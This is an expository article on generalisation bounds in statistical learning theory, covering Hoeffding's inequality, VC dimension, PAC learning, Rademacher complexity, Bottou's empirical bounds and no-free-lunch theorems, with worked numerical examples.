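# Worst-case generalisation bounds, typical-case behaviour, and why deep networks generalise

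## What does it mean for a classifier to generalise?

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a program that has learned from examples to do well on new ones. A spam filter, for example, is of little use unless it correctly sorts messages it wasn't trained on. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when programs generalise. Its best-known results are generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s, and Valiant in 1984, built the framework in which theorists still state many of these bounds. For modern neural networks, the bounds usually exceed 100% error, although the networks often make few mistakes on new data. Some theorists are therefore looking for tighter bounds. Others think worst-case error is the wrong thing to bound and prefer to calculate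 typical error, which is the
 value close to the error of nearly all classifiers that fit the data.

### Examples, errors and the gap

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) starts with a teacher who wants to use a student's average homework grade to predict whether the student will pass the final exam, and who has last year's records to learn from. Each record is an example, made up of an input x (the grade) and a label y (pass or fail). A classifier h is any rule that turns an input into a label, such as "pass if the grade is above 60". The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that the learning method could output, which here contains one rule for each possible threshold.

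The theory assumes that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from the same fixed but unknown probability distribution, called the data distribution D. If this year's exam is harder than last year's, the assumption fails and the classical guarantees no longer apply.

The training error, L_S(h), is the fraction of the n examples in the training set S that h mislabels. The true error, L_D(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new example drawn from D. We can compute the training error from the data, but computing the true error requires knowing D. The generalisation gap is L_D(h) − L_S(h).

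Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, points out that "generalization error" is used for both the true error and the gap between true and training error, and that people care about the true error while the classical tools are good for the gap. A classifier with a smaller gap can have a larger true error. A rule that ignores its input and flips a coin has a gap of about zero but is useless. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, makes no training errors (unless two identical inputs carry different labels), so its gap equals its true error, but it may still be the better classifier.

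A neural network is a classifier built in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable parameters, called weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Stochastic gradient descent sets the weights, starting from random values. At each step it takes a new small batch of training examples, finds the direction in which a small change to the weights would most reduce a smooth stand-in for the error on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

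A model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than training examples, and a classifier is interpolating if it makes no errors on its training set. Modern networks are often both. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes networks with millions more parameters than examples, which practitioners train to zero error and then keep training. A standard bound limits the generalisation gap to roughly √(p/n) for p parameters and n examples. Once p reaches n, the bound is vacuous, because the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway. Many settings of the weights then fit the training set perfectly, but some do well on new data and others do terribly. The difference must come from the data or from the method's inductive bias, meaning its preference among classifiers that fit equally well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore studies representation,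 training dynamics and statistical selection as a coupled system, whereas classical theory mainly studied a class of functions.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

Suppose that somebody hands over a finished classifier h together with n fresh examples that had no influence on it. How far can the error on those examples be from the true error? Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives the answer:

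P( |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The probability is over the draw of the fresh sample S. The proof is short, and we go through it because one of its steps fails later. For each of the n examples, let Zᵢ = 1 if h mislabels example i and 0 otherwise. The Zᵢ are independent, and each equals 1 with probability L_D(h).

1. Take the amount by which the sum of the Zᵢ exceeds its mean, multiply it by some λ > 0 and exponentiate. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c) limits the chance of an excess of nε to the average of this exponential divided by exp(λnε).
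2. Because the Zᵢ are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages.
3. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), because each Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1.
4. What remains is exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers a shortfall, hence the factor 2.

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the form that people use in practice:

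ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With n = 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so measured and true error differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points. Halving this margin takes four times the data, so with 40,000 examples it is 0.7 points. With 100 examples it is 13.6 points. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% on the same 10,000 examples widens the margin only to about 1.9 points.

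The formula contains neither D nor the number of parameters, so a network with a billion weights gets the same margin as a one-line rule. But the inequality must also hold for the least favourable error rate, which can make the margin wider than a particular classifier needs. For a classifier whose true error is 5%, the measured error on 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. About 95% of samples therefore give a measured error within roughly 0.4 points of the truth, compared with the formula's margin of 1.4 points.

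Seldin stresses that the randomness is in the sample. The true error is a fixed number, and the 95% is the share of possible test sets on which the measured error is close to it. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, and someone who sees only those tosses cannot tell that they are unrepresentative.

### Why the formula fails on the training data

Hoeffding's formula can fail badly when it is applied to the training error instead of the test error, as an example from Seldin shows. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the training set is n random draws from them (with possible repeats), and the hypothesis class contains every possible table from ID numbers to "even" or "odd". Some table in the class fits the training set perfectly, but it can only guess for the students outside the training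 set, who make up at least half of the total. Its true error is therefore at least 1/4 on average. With 20,000 students and 10,000 draws, repeats mean that the draws reach only about 39% of the students, so the expected error is about 30%. Hoeffding's formula, misapplied to the training error of zero, would give a bound of at most 1.4%.

The proof fails at its first step because it requires a classifier fixed in advance, for which each Zᵢ equals 1 with probability L_D(h). A table built from the sample makes every Zᵢ equal 0 by construction, whatever its true error, so the average of the Zᵢ carries no information about that error.

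Choosing the classifier with the best score on a sample can mislead even when nobody builds a lookup table. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Similarly, a classifier that guesses at random between two labels has a 1/1024 chance of labelling ten examples correctly. Among 1,000 such classifiers guessing independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%.

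Nagarajan describes the same failure in terms of bad samples. For each classifier h, there is a set of samples on which its measured error is misleading, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this set has probability at most δ. The inequality doesn't identify which samples are in the set, and different classifiers can have different sets. In the birthday example, every possible training set is a bad sample for the table built from it, so the bad sets together cover all possible training sets even though each one is small.

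A test score is biased if the test set was also used to choose the classifier. This happens when a researcher measures a nearest-neighbour rule on the test set, dislikes the result, then tries a neural network and keeps it because it scored better on the same data. Seldin's remedy is either to keep fresh data locked away until the final evaluation or to correct explicitly for the selection. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes a classifier estimated from a separate training set, for which the inequality holds, from one estimated from the sample used to measure it, for which the inequality fails. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) does apply the fixed-classifier rule to training error, but only as a diagnostic for comparison, and checks by simulation how often the rule holds.

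### What a guarantee ranges over

The mistake in the previous section comes down to the position of three words. Hoeffding's inequality has this form:

for every D, **for every h**: P_S( L_D(h) − L_S(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

A guarantee for a classifier chosen after looking at S needs something stronger:

for every D: P_S( **for every h in the class**, L_D(h) − L_S(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

In the upper line, each classifier may have its own unlucky samples. The lower line requires uniform convergence, which means that a single draw of S is good for all classifiers at once, and so also for whichever one training selects. The "for every D" in front is a separate requirement. Nagarajan drops it and studies uniform convergence over classifiers for one distribution at a time. With it, the bound is distribution-free, and a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible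 way) makes such a bound possible.

A theorist can also bound only the output A(S) of a particular learning algorithm A, instead of all classifiers. That leaves four things a guarantee can range over.

| Guarantee | Data distributions | Classifiers | Learning algorithms | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding on a test set | every one | one, fixed before the test sample | any that never used the test sample | all but a fraction δ |
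| Distribution-free uniform convergence | every one | all in the class at once | any that outputs a member of the class | all but a fraction δ |
| Uniform convergence for one distribution | one | all in the class at once | any that outputs a member of the class | all but a fraction δ |
| Algorithm-specific bound | every one | only the algorithm's output | one | all but a fraction δ, or the average |
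| Algorithm- and distribution-specific bound | one, or a stated family | only the algorithm's output | one | all but a fraction δ, or the average |

"Worst case" has a different meaning in each column, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Over distributions, the worst case is the hardest data source that the theorem allows. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that this source may change with the sample size, whereas a practitioner has one source and collects more data from it. An invented family of learning curves shows how much that matters. Suppose that on the k-th distribution the error after n examples is (1/k)·exp(−n/k). On every single distribution the error falls exponentially. But the worst distribution at sample size n is the one with k = n, where the error is 1/(e·n), and so the worst-case curve falls only like 1/n.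 No actual data source follows that curve; it is the upper envelope of all the others. In quantifiers, the classical guarantee fixes its constants before D, and what Bousquet and colleagues call universal learning lets them depend on D:

- uniform: there are an algorithm and a constant C such that, for every D and every n, the expected error is at most C·r(n);
- universal: there is an algorithm such that, for every D, there are constants C and c with expected error at most C·r(cn) for every n.

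*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) gives a setting with squared loss in which no deterministic algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee, at any sample size, than always predicting 1/2. The same problems are still learnable at a nearly exponential rate if the constants may depend on the distribution.

The worst case over classifiers is the one in the class whose true error most exceeds its error on the sample. In the birthday example, this is the table that is right about every student in the sample and wrong about all the others, with a true error of about 61%. A uniform convergence bound has to hold even for this table. A learning method that sees only the sample is unlikely to find it, because getting every unseen birthday wrong requires knowing them all.

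Requiring a bound to hold for every algorithm amounts to requiring it to hold for every classifier in the class. For each distribution D, one possible algorithm has knowledge of D built in and searches, on each sample, for the classifier with the largest gap. A bound that holds for this algorithm holds for every classifier in the class. Requiring a bound to hold only for one real algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent, is therefore substantially weaker. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, classify bounds by whether they depend on the algorithm and on the distribution, and recommend work on bounds for specific combinations of the two.

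The standard "worst-case bound" is worst-case over distributions and classifiers, but holds only with high probability over samples. Ten thousand independent draws could all produce the same photograph, and no useful guarantee could hold for such a sample. The δ in the bound is the maximum probability of drawing a sample for which the bound fails.

### Certifying, predicting and explaining

People want a theory of generalisation to certify, predict or explain a classifier's error. Certifying the error means giving an upper bound, with known confidence, on the true error of a particular trained classifier. Predicting it means estimating the error, or at least ranking classifiers correctly, with or without a guarantee. Explaining it means saying why training on a particular kind of data led to a classifier with low error. Nagarajan makes a similar distinction between explanation and prediction,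 and adds a practical use, designing better training methods.

A test set already certifies a classifier's performance very well. The 1.4-point margin holds for any network and shrinks with more test data. But the test set uses up labelled examples that could have gone into training, which is one reason to want certificates that do not need one. Certification has become its own specialism. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), for example, limits its survey of the field to "computable numerical certificates for a fixed trained predictor".

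A method can predict a network's test error closely without any guarantee that it will always do so. Nagarajan trained pairs of networks on the same kind of data and counted how often the two disagreed on unlabelled images. On 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the networks had an average test error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images when their training data, starting weights and data order all differed. Such a close match is not guaranteed. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 59% of images, while their error was 68%.

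Neither of these explains why a network does well on new data. Saying that it does so because it did well on held-out data only repeats the observation. Gastpar and colleagues call validation a post hoc measurement, and contrast it with a bound that predicts how learning algorithms behave across a wide range of conditions. Nagarajan at first proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, which in practice means only the training data. He also suggests judging an explanatory bound less by its size than by whether it changes with the actual generalisation gap, for instance by growing when labels get noisier but not when the network gets wider. By that standard, a bound of 5,000% could have some explanatory value, even though it would certify nothing about the network's error.

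At the end of the thesis, Nagarajan doubts his own rule in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. Suppose that the data fall into a few tight clusters, each with a single label. The optimist would let an explanation cite the clusters and say that the learner did well because it was lucky in its data. The pessimist replies that the learner had only a finite sample, so the explanation must still show how it recovered the clusters from that sample. They agree that an explanation must account for what the learner inferred from its training data, but may assume favourable facts about the distribution that no sample of that size could have revealed. Nagarajan leaves to future work the question of which properties of real images belong in each category.

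## How can a bound hold for every data distribution?

Hoeffding's inequality covers a single classifier fixed in advance. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, extended it to all the classifiers in a class at once, including many infinite classes, without assuming anything about the distribution. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which classes a program can learn in a feasible number of steps. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, showed that the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which came from the earlier work on uniform convergence, determines which classes are learnable in Valiant's sense, setting running time aside.

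A guarantee can hold for every distribution because it concerns only the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and true error. If the labels are coin flips, every classifier has a true error of 50%, and in a small class even the best training error will be close to 50%, so the gap is small even though the classifier has learned nothing. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, split a classifier's excess error into two parts. The first is how much worse the best classifier in the class does than the best classifier of any kind, and estimating it usually requires knowledge of the target. The second is how much worse the chosen classifier does than the best in the class, and theorists can bound this part for every distribution.

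### A finite class

Suppose that the hypothesis class H contains a finite number |H| of classifiers. Call a sample bad for h if L_S(h) and L_D(h) differ by more than ε on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of drawing a sample that is bad for a given h is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The probability of drawing a sample that is bad for at least one classifier is at most the sum of these probabilities, a step known as the union bound:

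P( some h in H has |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·|H|·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in H at once,

|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The only new term is ln|H|, which grows slowly with the number of classifiers. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin was 1.4 percentage points for one fixed classifier. It is 2.3 points for a thousand classifiers and 3.0 for a million. But there are 2^20,000 ways to fill in the previous section's birthday table for 20,000 students, which raises the margin for 10,000 draws to 83 points. The bound therefore guarantees only that a table with no training errors has a true error of at most 83%, while guessing by coin flip would give an error of about 50%.

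The derivation is loose in two places. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the least favourable error rate, so its slack comes from taking the worst case over distributions. The union bound's slack comes from the classifiers, because it adds up the probabilities of their bad samples as if no sample were bad for two of them. Pass marks of 60 and 60.01 classify almost every student alike, so nearly the same samples are bad for both. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech, if the bad samples overlap, it may be possible to use a much larger class of classifiers than the union bound suggests.

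A better bound is available for classifiers that make no training errors. If h has a true error above ε, it labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). After a union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier in H has a true error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is 0.17%, against 3.0% from the general formula. This bound is smaller because, as Zhao explains, the proof only needs to rule out a bad classifier labelling every example correctly, rather than estimate every classifier's error accurately.

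### A second sample in place of the distribution

The finite-class bound is useless for the teacher who wants a pass mark, because there are infinitely many possible pass marks and ln|H| is therefore infinite. But the pass marks can split any particular n students into passes and fails in at most n + 1 ways, one for each position of the mark among the sorted grades. The union bound can't be applied directly to those n + 1 splits, because two pass marks that agree on the whole sample may still have different true errors, which depend on students outside it.

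Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this with a second sample S′, also of n examples, which later authors call the ghost sample. It exists only in the proof, where the error on S′ replaces the true error, so the proof depends only on 2n examples. The argument has four steps.

1. Symmetrisation. Suppose that S is bad, so that some h has a gap above ε. The ghost sample had no influence on which h this is, so h counts as fixed in advance as far as S′ is concerned. Its error on S′ has a variance of at most 1/(4n), and Chebyshev's inequality then puts it within ε/2 of the true error with probability at least 1/2, provided that n ≥ 2/ε². When that happens, the errors of h on S and S′ differ by at least ε/2. So the probability of a bad S is at most twice the probability that some h has errors on the two samples that differ by ε/2.
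2. Shuffling. Put all 2n examples in one pile and forget which sample each came from. Because they are independent draws from the same distribution, every way of dealing them into two halves is equally likely. Once the pile is fixed, the deal is the only randomness left.
3. One labelling. A given h mislabels some fixed number of the 2n examples. The chance that a random deal splits these mistakes so unevenly that the error rates of the halves differ by ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−nε²/8).
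4. Union bound. Classifiers that label all 2n examples alike have the same errors under every deal, so one representative for each labelling is enough. Let m(2n) be the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any 2n inputs.

Together the steps give the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality, for n ≥ 2/ε²:

P( some h in H has |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4·m(2n)·exp(−nε²/8)

The bound holds for every data distribution D because of the second step. The deal has the same probabilities whatever D is, just as a well-shuffled pack gives fair hands whatever is printed on the cards. The proof only requires that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

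Each step loosens the bound. The exponent has gone from 2nε² in Hoeffding's inequality to nε²/8, and this change alone requires sixteen times as many examples for the same margin. It comes from the method of proof, chiefly the comparison with a second noisy sample, and not from the distributions or the classifiers. The fourth step adds looseness from both of those sources. It takes the largest number of labellings on any 2n inputs, and so assumes the least convenient inputs, which the actual distribution may almost never produce. It also applies the union bound again, now to labellings instead of classifiers, and so ignores overlaps as before.

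### Counting labellings

The function m(n) is the growth function of the class. It cannot exceed 2^n, the number of ways to assign one of two labels to each of n inputs. If it equals 2^n for every n, the inequality is vacuous, because m(2n) then grows much faster than exp(−nε²/8) shrinks. The bound is useful only for classes whose growth function eventually falls below 2^n.

A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension, written k here, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. A single shattered set of size m shows that k is at least m, even if the class shatters no other set of that size. Proving that k is less than m requires showing that the class shatters no set of size m.

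The Sauer-Shelah lemma links the VC dimension to the growth function. If the VC dimension is k, then for every n ≥ k ≥ 1

m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k) ≤ (en/k)^k

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. A growth function is therefore either 2^n for ever or at most a polynomial, with nothing in between. With k = 3 and 100 inputs, the sum is 166,751, whereas 2^100 is about 10^30.

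The proof removes one input at a time. Among the labellings that the class produces on the first n − 1 inputs, let b be the number that can be extended to the last input with either label, and a the number that can be extended with only one. The class then produces a + 2b = (a + b) + b labellings on all n inputs. The first term, a + b, is the number of labellings of n − 1 inputs by a class with VC dimension at most k. The b labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter any k inputs, because the class would then shatter those k and the last input, which is k + 1 inputs. They therefore form a class with VC dimension at most k − 1. Applying the lemma to each term and adding the binomial coefficients as in Pascal's triangle gives the sum for n inputs.

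Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this induction in 1971 to prove a slightly weaker bound, with k + 1 in the exponent. Sauer and Shelah each published the sharp form in 1972. The lemma adds some slack of its own, because it gives the largest growth function possible for a class with VC dimension k, and a particular class may produce far fewer labellings.

### Thresholds and linear classifiers

Pass marks have VC dimension 1. The rule "pass if the grade is above t" can give a single student either label, depending on t. But if two students have different grades, no choice of t passes the lower grade and fails the higher one. The lemma then gives m(n) ≤ n + 1, which is exactly the number of labellings that pass marks produce.

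A linear classifier in d dimensions labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights. Its VC dimension is d + 1. It is at least d + 1 because the classifier can produce every labelling of the origin and the point one unit along each of the d axes. Setting b = y₀/2 and wᵢ = yᵢ gives the origin the label y₀ and the i-th axis point the label yᵢ, where each label is +1 or −1. This works because w·x + b equals y₀/2 at the origin and yᵢ + y₀/2 at the i-th axis point, which has the sign of yᵢ.

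Linear classifiers cannot shatter any set of d + 2 points in d dimensions, because any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing them) share a point (Radon's theorem). If a linear boundary separated the two groups, the shared point would lie on both sides of it, which is impossible. For example, if one pair of opposite corners of a square has one label and the other pair has another, no straight line separates the pairs, because the diagonals cross.

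In both examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but the two are not always equal. Zhao gives the standard counterexample, the rule that labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax). It has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on any number of well-chosen points. The VC dimension can also be much smaller than the number of classifiers suggests. Blumer and colleagues considered linear classifiers with d yes-or-no inputs. There are between 2^(d(d−1)/2) and 2^(d²) such classifiers. With 100 inputs there are at least 2^4,950, so ln|H| is above 3,400, but the VC dimension is at most 101.

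### What the inequality gives

For pass marks, m(2n) = 2n + 1. With 10,000 students and 95% confidence, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality gives a margin of 10.7 percentage points. If a pass mark has a training error of 15%, the teacher can be confident that its true error is below 26%, however the grades are distributed and however the teacher chose the mark. With 1,000 students the margin is 31 points, and with 100,000 it is 3.6. The bound is useful here, although it needs a lot of data for a very simple rule.

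We know exactly how much of the 10.7 points is necessary for a closely related problem, in which the teacher estimates the share of students with grades up to t, for every t at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis treat this as an example, and their inequality again gives 10.7 points. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality also holds for every distribution and for all t together, but with the constant that Massart proved in 1990, it gives 1.4 points, the same as for a single t fixed in advance. In this case, nearly all the looseness comes from the proof, and almost none comes from requiring the bound to hold for every distribution and every t.

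An example from Blumer and colleagues shows a similar difference. The concept to learn is "medium build" in men, defined as the rectangle of weights between 150 and 185 pounds and heights between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, so it can err only inside the true rectangle, near the edges. The proof uses a strip along each of the four edges, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If every strip contains at least one example, the learner's error is below ε. The probability that n examples miss some strip is at most 4·exp(−εn/4), so (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep it at or below δ. For an error of 5% with 95% confidence, that is 351 men. Rectangles have VC dimension 4, for which the general theorem in the same paper gives 5,135 men. Both numbers hold for every distribution of heights and weights. But the theorem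 covers every rule that outputs a rectangle consistent with the data, while the direct argument uses the fact that this learner picks the smallest one.

### Learnability as a definition

Valiant's definition of learnability later became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class H of classifiers is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, once it has n(ε, δ) labelled examples, outputs a classifier with true error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The same algorithm and sample size must work for every distribution of inputs and every target classifier in H that could supply the labels.

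Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time. His original setting differed in some details from the modern one. The learner received only positive examples, from a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature", and could sometimes query an oracle. The program it produced could miss a small fraction of the positive cases but could never wrongly answer yes. Blumer and colleagues first set running time aside and proved that, apart from trivial classes and some technical exceptions, a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. An argument like the one above shows that a finite dimension is sufficient. The converse needs a lower bound showing that no learner can succeed on a class that shatters arbitrarily large sets.

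The agnostic version of the definition drops the assumption that some classifier in H is always right. The learner must instead come within ε of the best classifier in the class. Uniform convergence delivers this at once. Let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest true error, and suppose that every gap in the class is at most ε/2. Then

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L_D(h*) + ε

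The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training error of all.

Course notes from the University of British Columbia say this definition is attractive because the guarantee is certain to apply to whatever problem one has, but also call it "an extremely worst-case kind of notion". The sample sizes reflect this. For a linear classifier with ten inputs (VC dimension 11), a formula in the notes guarantees an error within 5 percentage points of the best in the class, with 95% confidence, from about 127,000 examples. A simplified version, from which the sample size can be read off directly, gives 1.7 million, and the thirteenfold increase comes entirely from the simplification. If some linear classifier is perfect, Blumer and colleagues' theorem guarantees an error of 5% from about 14,000 examples. All three figures are sample sizes that can be proved sufficient, not estimates of how many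 examples a practitioner would need.

### Random labels instead of the worst inputs

In their 1971 paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis also asked when uniform convergence holds for one given distribution. They counted the labellings a class can produce on n inputs drawn from that distribution, rather than the largest number on any n inputs, and averaged the logarithm of this count. Uniform convergence holds exactly when this average, divided by n, tends to zero as n grows. For example, if a university has an unlimited supply of ID numbers, the class of all birthday tables has infinite VC dimension. But if the data source draws only from the same ten students, the tables produce at most 1,024 labellings on any sample, so their training errors converge uniformly to their true errors.

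Rademacher complexity turns this kind of dependence on the data into a practical bound. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, were among those who developed it for classification. Write the labels as +1 and −1. Take a sample of n inputs, toss a fair coin σᵢ = ±1 for each, and find the classifier in H that agrees best with the coins. The complexity is the average agreement:

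R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ]

The average is over the coins and over samples from D. (Bartlett and Mendelson's definition has an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value.) R(H) equals 1 minus twice the average of the lowest training error that the class can reach on coin-flip labels. A single classifier gets half of the coins wrong on average, so its complexity is 0. A class that can fit any labels on the sample has complexity 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

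L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + R(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The proof reuses the ghost sample. Let G be the largest value of L_D(h) − L_S(h) in the class.

1. Replacing one training example changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for functions of many independent variables, therefore keeps G within √(ln(1/δ)/2n) of its average, except with probability δ.
2. The average of G is at most the average of the largest L_S′(h) − L_S(h), where S′ is a ghost sample.
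3. Swapping the i-th example of S with the i-th example of S′ changes no probabilities, so we can decide each swap by the coin σᵢ.
4. Separating the two samples leaves two equal terms, each of which is at most R(H)/2.

Unlike the 1971 proof, this one never replaces the inputs with the worst possible ones. The birthday tables show the effect. If all 20,000 students are equally likely and the sample has 10,000 draws, R(H) is about 0.80 and the bound is useless. If the source draws only ten students, each turns up about a thousand times. A table has only one entry per student, so it can't match a thousand coin flips, and R(H) falls to about 0.025. The margin, including the last term, is 3.7 points. The VC dimension is 20,000 in both cases.

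Rademacher complexity also gives a better bound for pass marks. If no two grades are equal, a random-walk calculation gives R(H) ≈ 1.6/√n. With 10,000 students that is 1.6 points, and the full margin is 2.8 points, against 10.7 from the Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality. (The new margin only limits how far the true error exceeds the training error, whereas the old one works in both directions, but this accounts for little of the difference.)

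Massart's lemma bounds R(H) in terms of m(n): R(H) ≤ √(2·ln m(n)/n). Mohri proves it in a few lines in *Foundations of Machine Learning* by replacing a maximum over labellings with a sum, which is another form of the union bound. For pass marks, the lemma gives 4.3 points instead of 1.6. A finer argument due to Dudley treats similar classifiers together and removes the logarithm. Bartlett and Mendelson use it to show that the Rademacher bound is never much worse than a constant times √(k/n) and can be considerably better.

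Bartlett and Mendelson show that R(H) can also be estimated from a single sample and a single set of coin tosses. With 10,000 examples, the estimate is within 2.7 points of the true value with 95% confidence. Computing it is difficult because it requires finding the classifier that best fits the random labels, which is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes.

The bound therefore no longer includes a worst case over distributions, but its "max" is still a worst case over classifiers. When all 20,000 students are equally likely, a teacher who answers "even" for everybody without looking at the data gets the same 0.80 as one who memorises the sample, if both choose from the class of all tables. This is because the bound has to cover the worst table in the class, whichever table a teacher chooses. Brown University's course slides *Rademacher Complexity* mention a partial remedy,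 the local Rademacher average, which takes the maximum only over classifiers close to the best one.

### How much each step costs in practice

*Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate* (Bottou, 2014) lists five sources of slack in the classical derivation: the worst-case distribution, the uniformity over classifiers, the symmetrisation step, the bound on the number of labellings, and the union bound. To find out which of them matter, Bottou started the proof at the shuffling step. He split a fixed set of examples at random into a training half and a test half, then examined how far apart the two error rates can be. This setup requires no unknown distribution or ghost sample, and it matches how researchers test classifiers.

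The data were 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the classifier was a neural network with 60,000 parameters. Over 1,000 random splits, the median training error was 7.5% and the median test error was 14%. Bottou considered it clear that such a network could produce all 2^1,000 patterns of right and wrong answers on these images. The resulting bound on the median test error was 125%. It came from counting every pattern the network could produce on the actual digits, without using a worst-case distribution or symmetrisation.

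Bottou then counted only the patterns that training produces on some split of the data. The bound would match the observed errors if there were only 62 such patterns. But 18,000 training runs gave 18,000 different patterns, from which Bottou inferred, with a little over 80% confidence, that there are more than 100 million. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the count, a count of 100 million would still put it within a factor of two of the observed deviation. The true count could be far larger, though, which would make the bound looser.

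The last possible source of looseness was the union bound, which would be nearly exact if the bad splits for different patterns were independent and rare. Bottou compared the networks from different splits in pairs. Typically, one network was right and the other wrong on about 75 of the 1,000 digits, compared with about 180 if their mistakes had been unrelated. The networks largely fail on the same digits, so their bad splits overlap, and the union bound counts the overlap many times. Grouping similar patterns and counting the groups gave bounds within a factor of two of the observed test error. This took thousands of training runs on a data set of 1,000 images.

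## For which data are these bounds tight?

A better way of counting classifiers brought Bottou's bound close to the error he observed. But no proof can make a distribution-free bound small for every class. If the class is rich enough, then for each learning method and each sample size there is a data distribution on which the method does badly. In the standard constructions, the training labels carry no information about the labels of other inputs.

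### No free lunch

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the simplest result of this kind, a no-free-lunch theorem. For any learning method A and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution D on which some classifier makes no errors, but the classifier A learns from n examples has a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

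1. Choose 2n inputs, make them equally likely, and toss a fair coin once for each to fix its label. Whatever the tosses, the classifier that records them makes no errors.
2. As with the birthday tables, the sample misses at least half of the inputs, and A can only guess their labels. Averaged over tosses and samples, A's true error is therefore at least 1/4.
3. If the average over all labellings is at least 1/4, then at least one labelling gives A an average error of at least 1/4. Fix that labelling. This is D.
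4. Let p be the probability that A's error on D is at least 1/8. The average error is then at most p + (1 − p)/8, which can only reach 1/4 if p ≥ 1/7.

*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises a lower bound on the worst-case error of any learning algorithm. The bound rises as the number of possible inputs grows. With 100 times as many possible inputs as training examples, for any algorithm there is some labelling that gives an average error of at least 49.5%.

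The worst case here is over distributions only. The classifier is whatever A outputs, not the worst one in a class, so a better analysis of A cannot improve the bound. But D depends on both A and n. A different method could do perfectly on the same D, for instance one that always outputs the right classifier regardless of the data.

Wolpert proved an averaged version in 1996. Averaged over all possible labellings of the inputs, every method is exactly 50% accurate on inputs outside the training set. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, connects this with Hume's problem of induction, but objects to drawing large conclusions from it, because the world is not uniformly random and experience shows that some classes of classifier work better than others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) goes further and argues that the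 problems people care about share a great deal of structure, which matches the inductive biases of neural networks. Wolpert's average gives labellings with that structure no extra weight, and nearly all labellings of a large set of inputs look like coin tosses.

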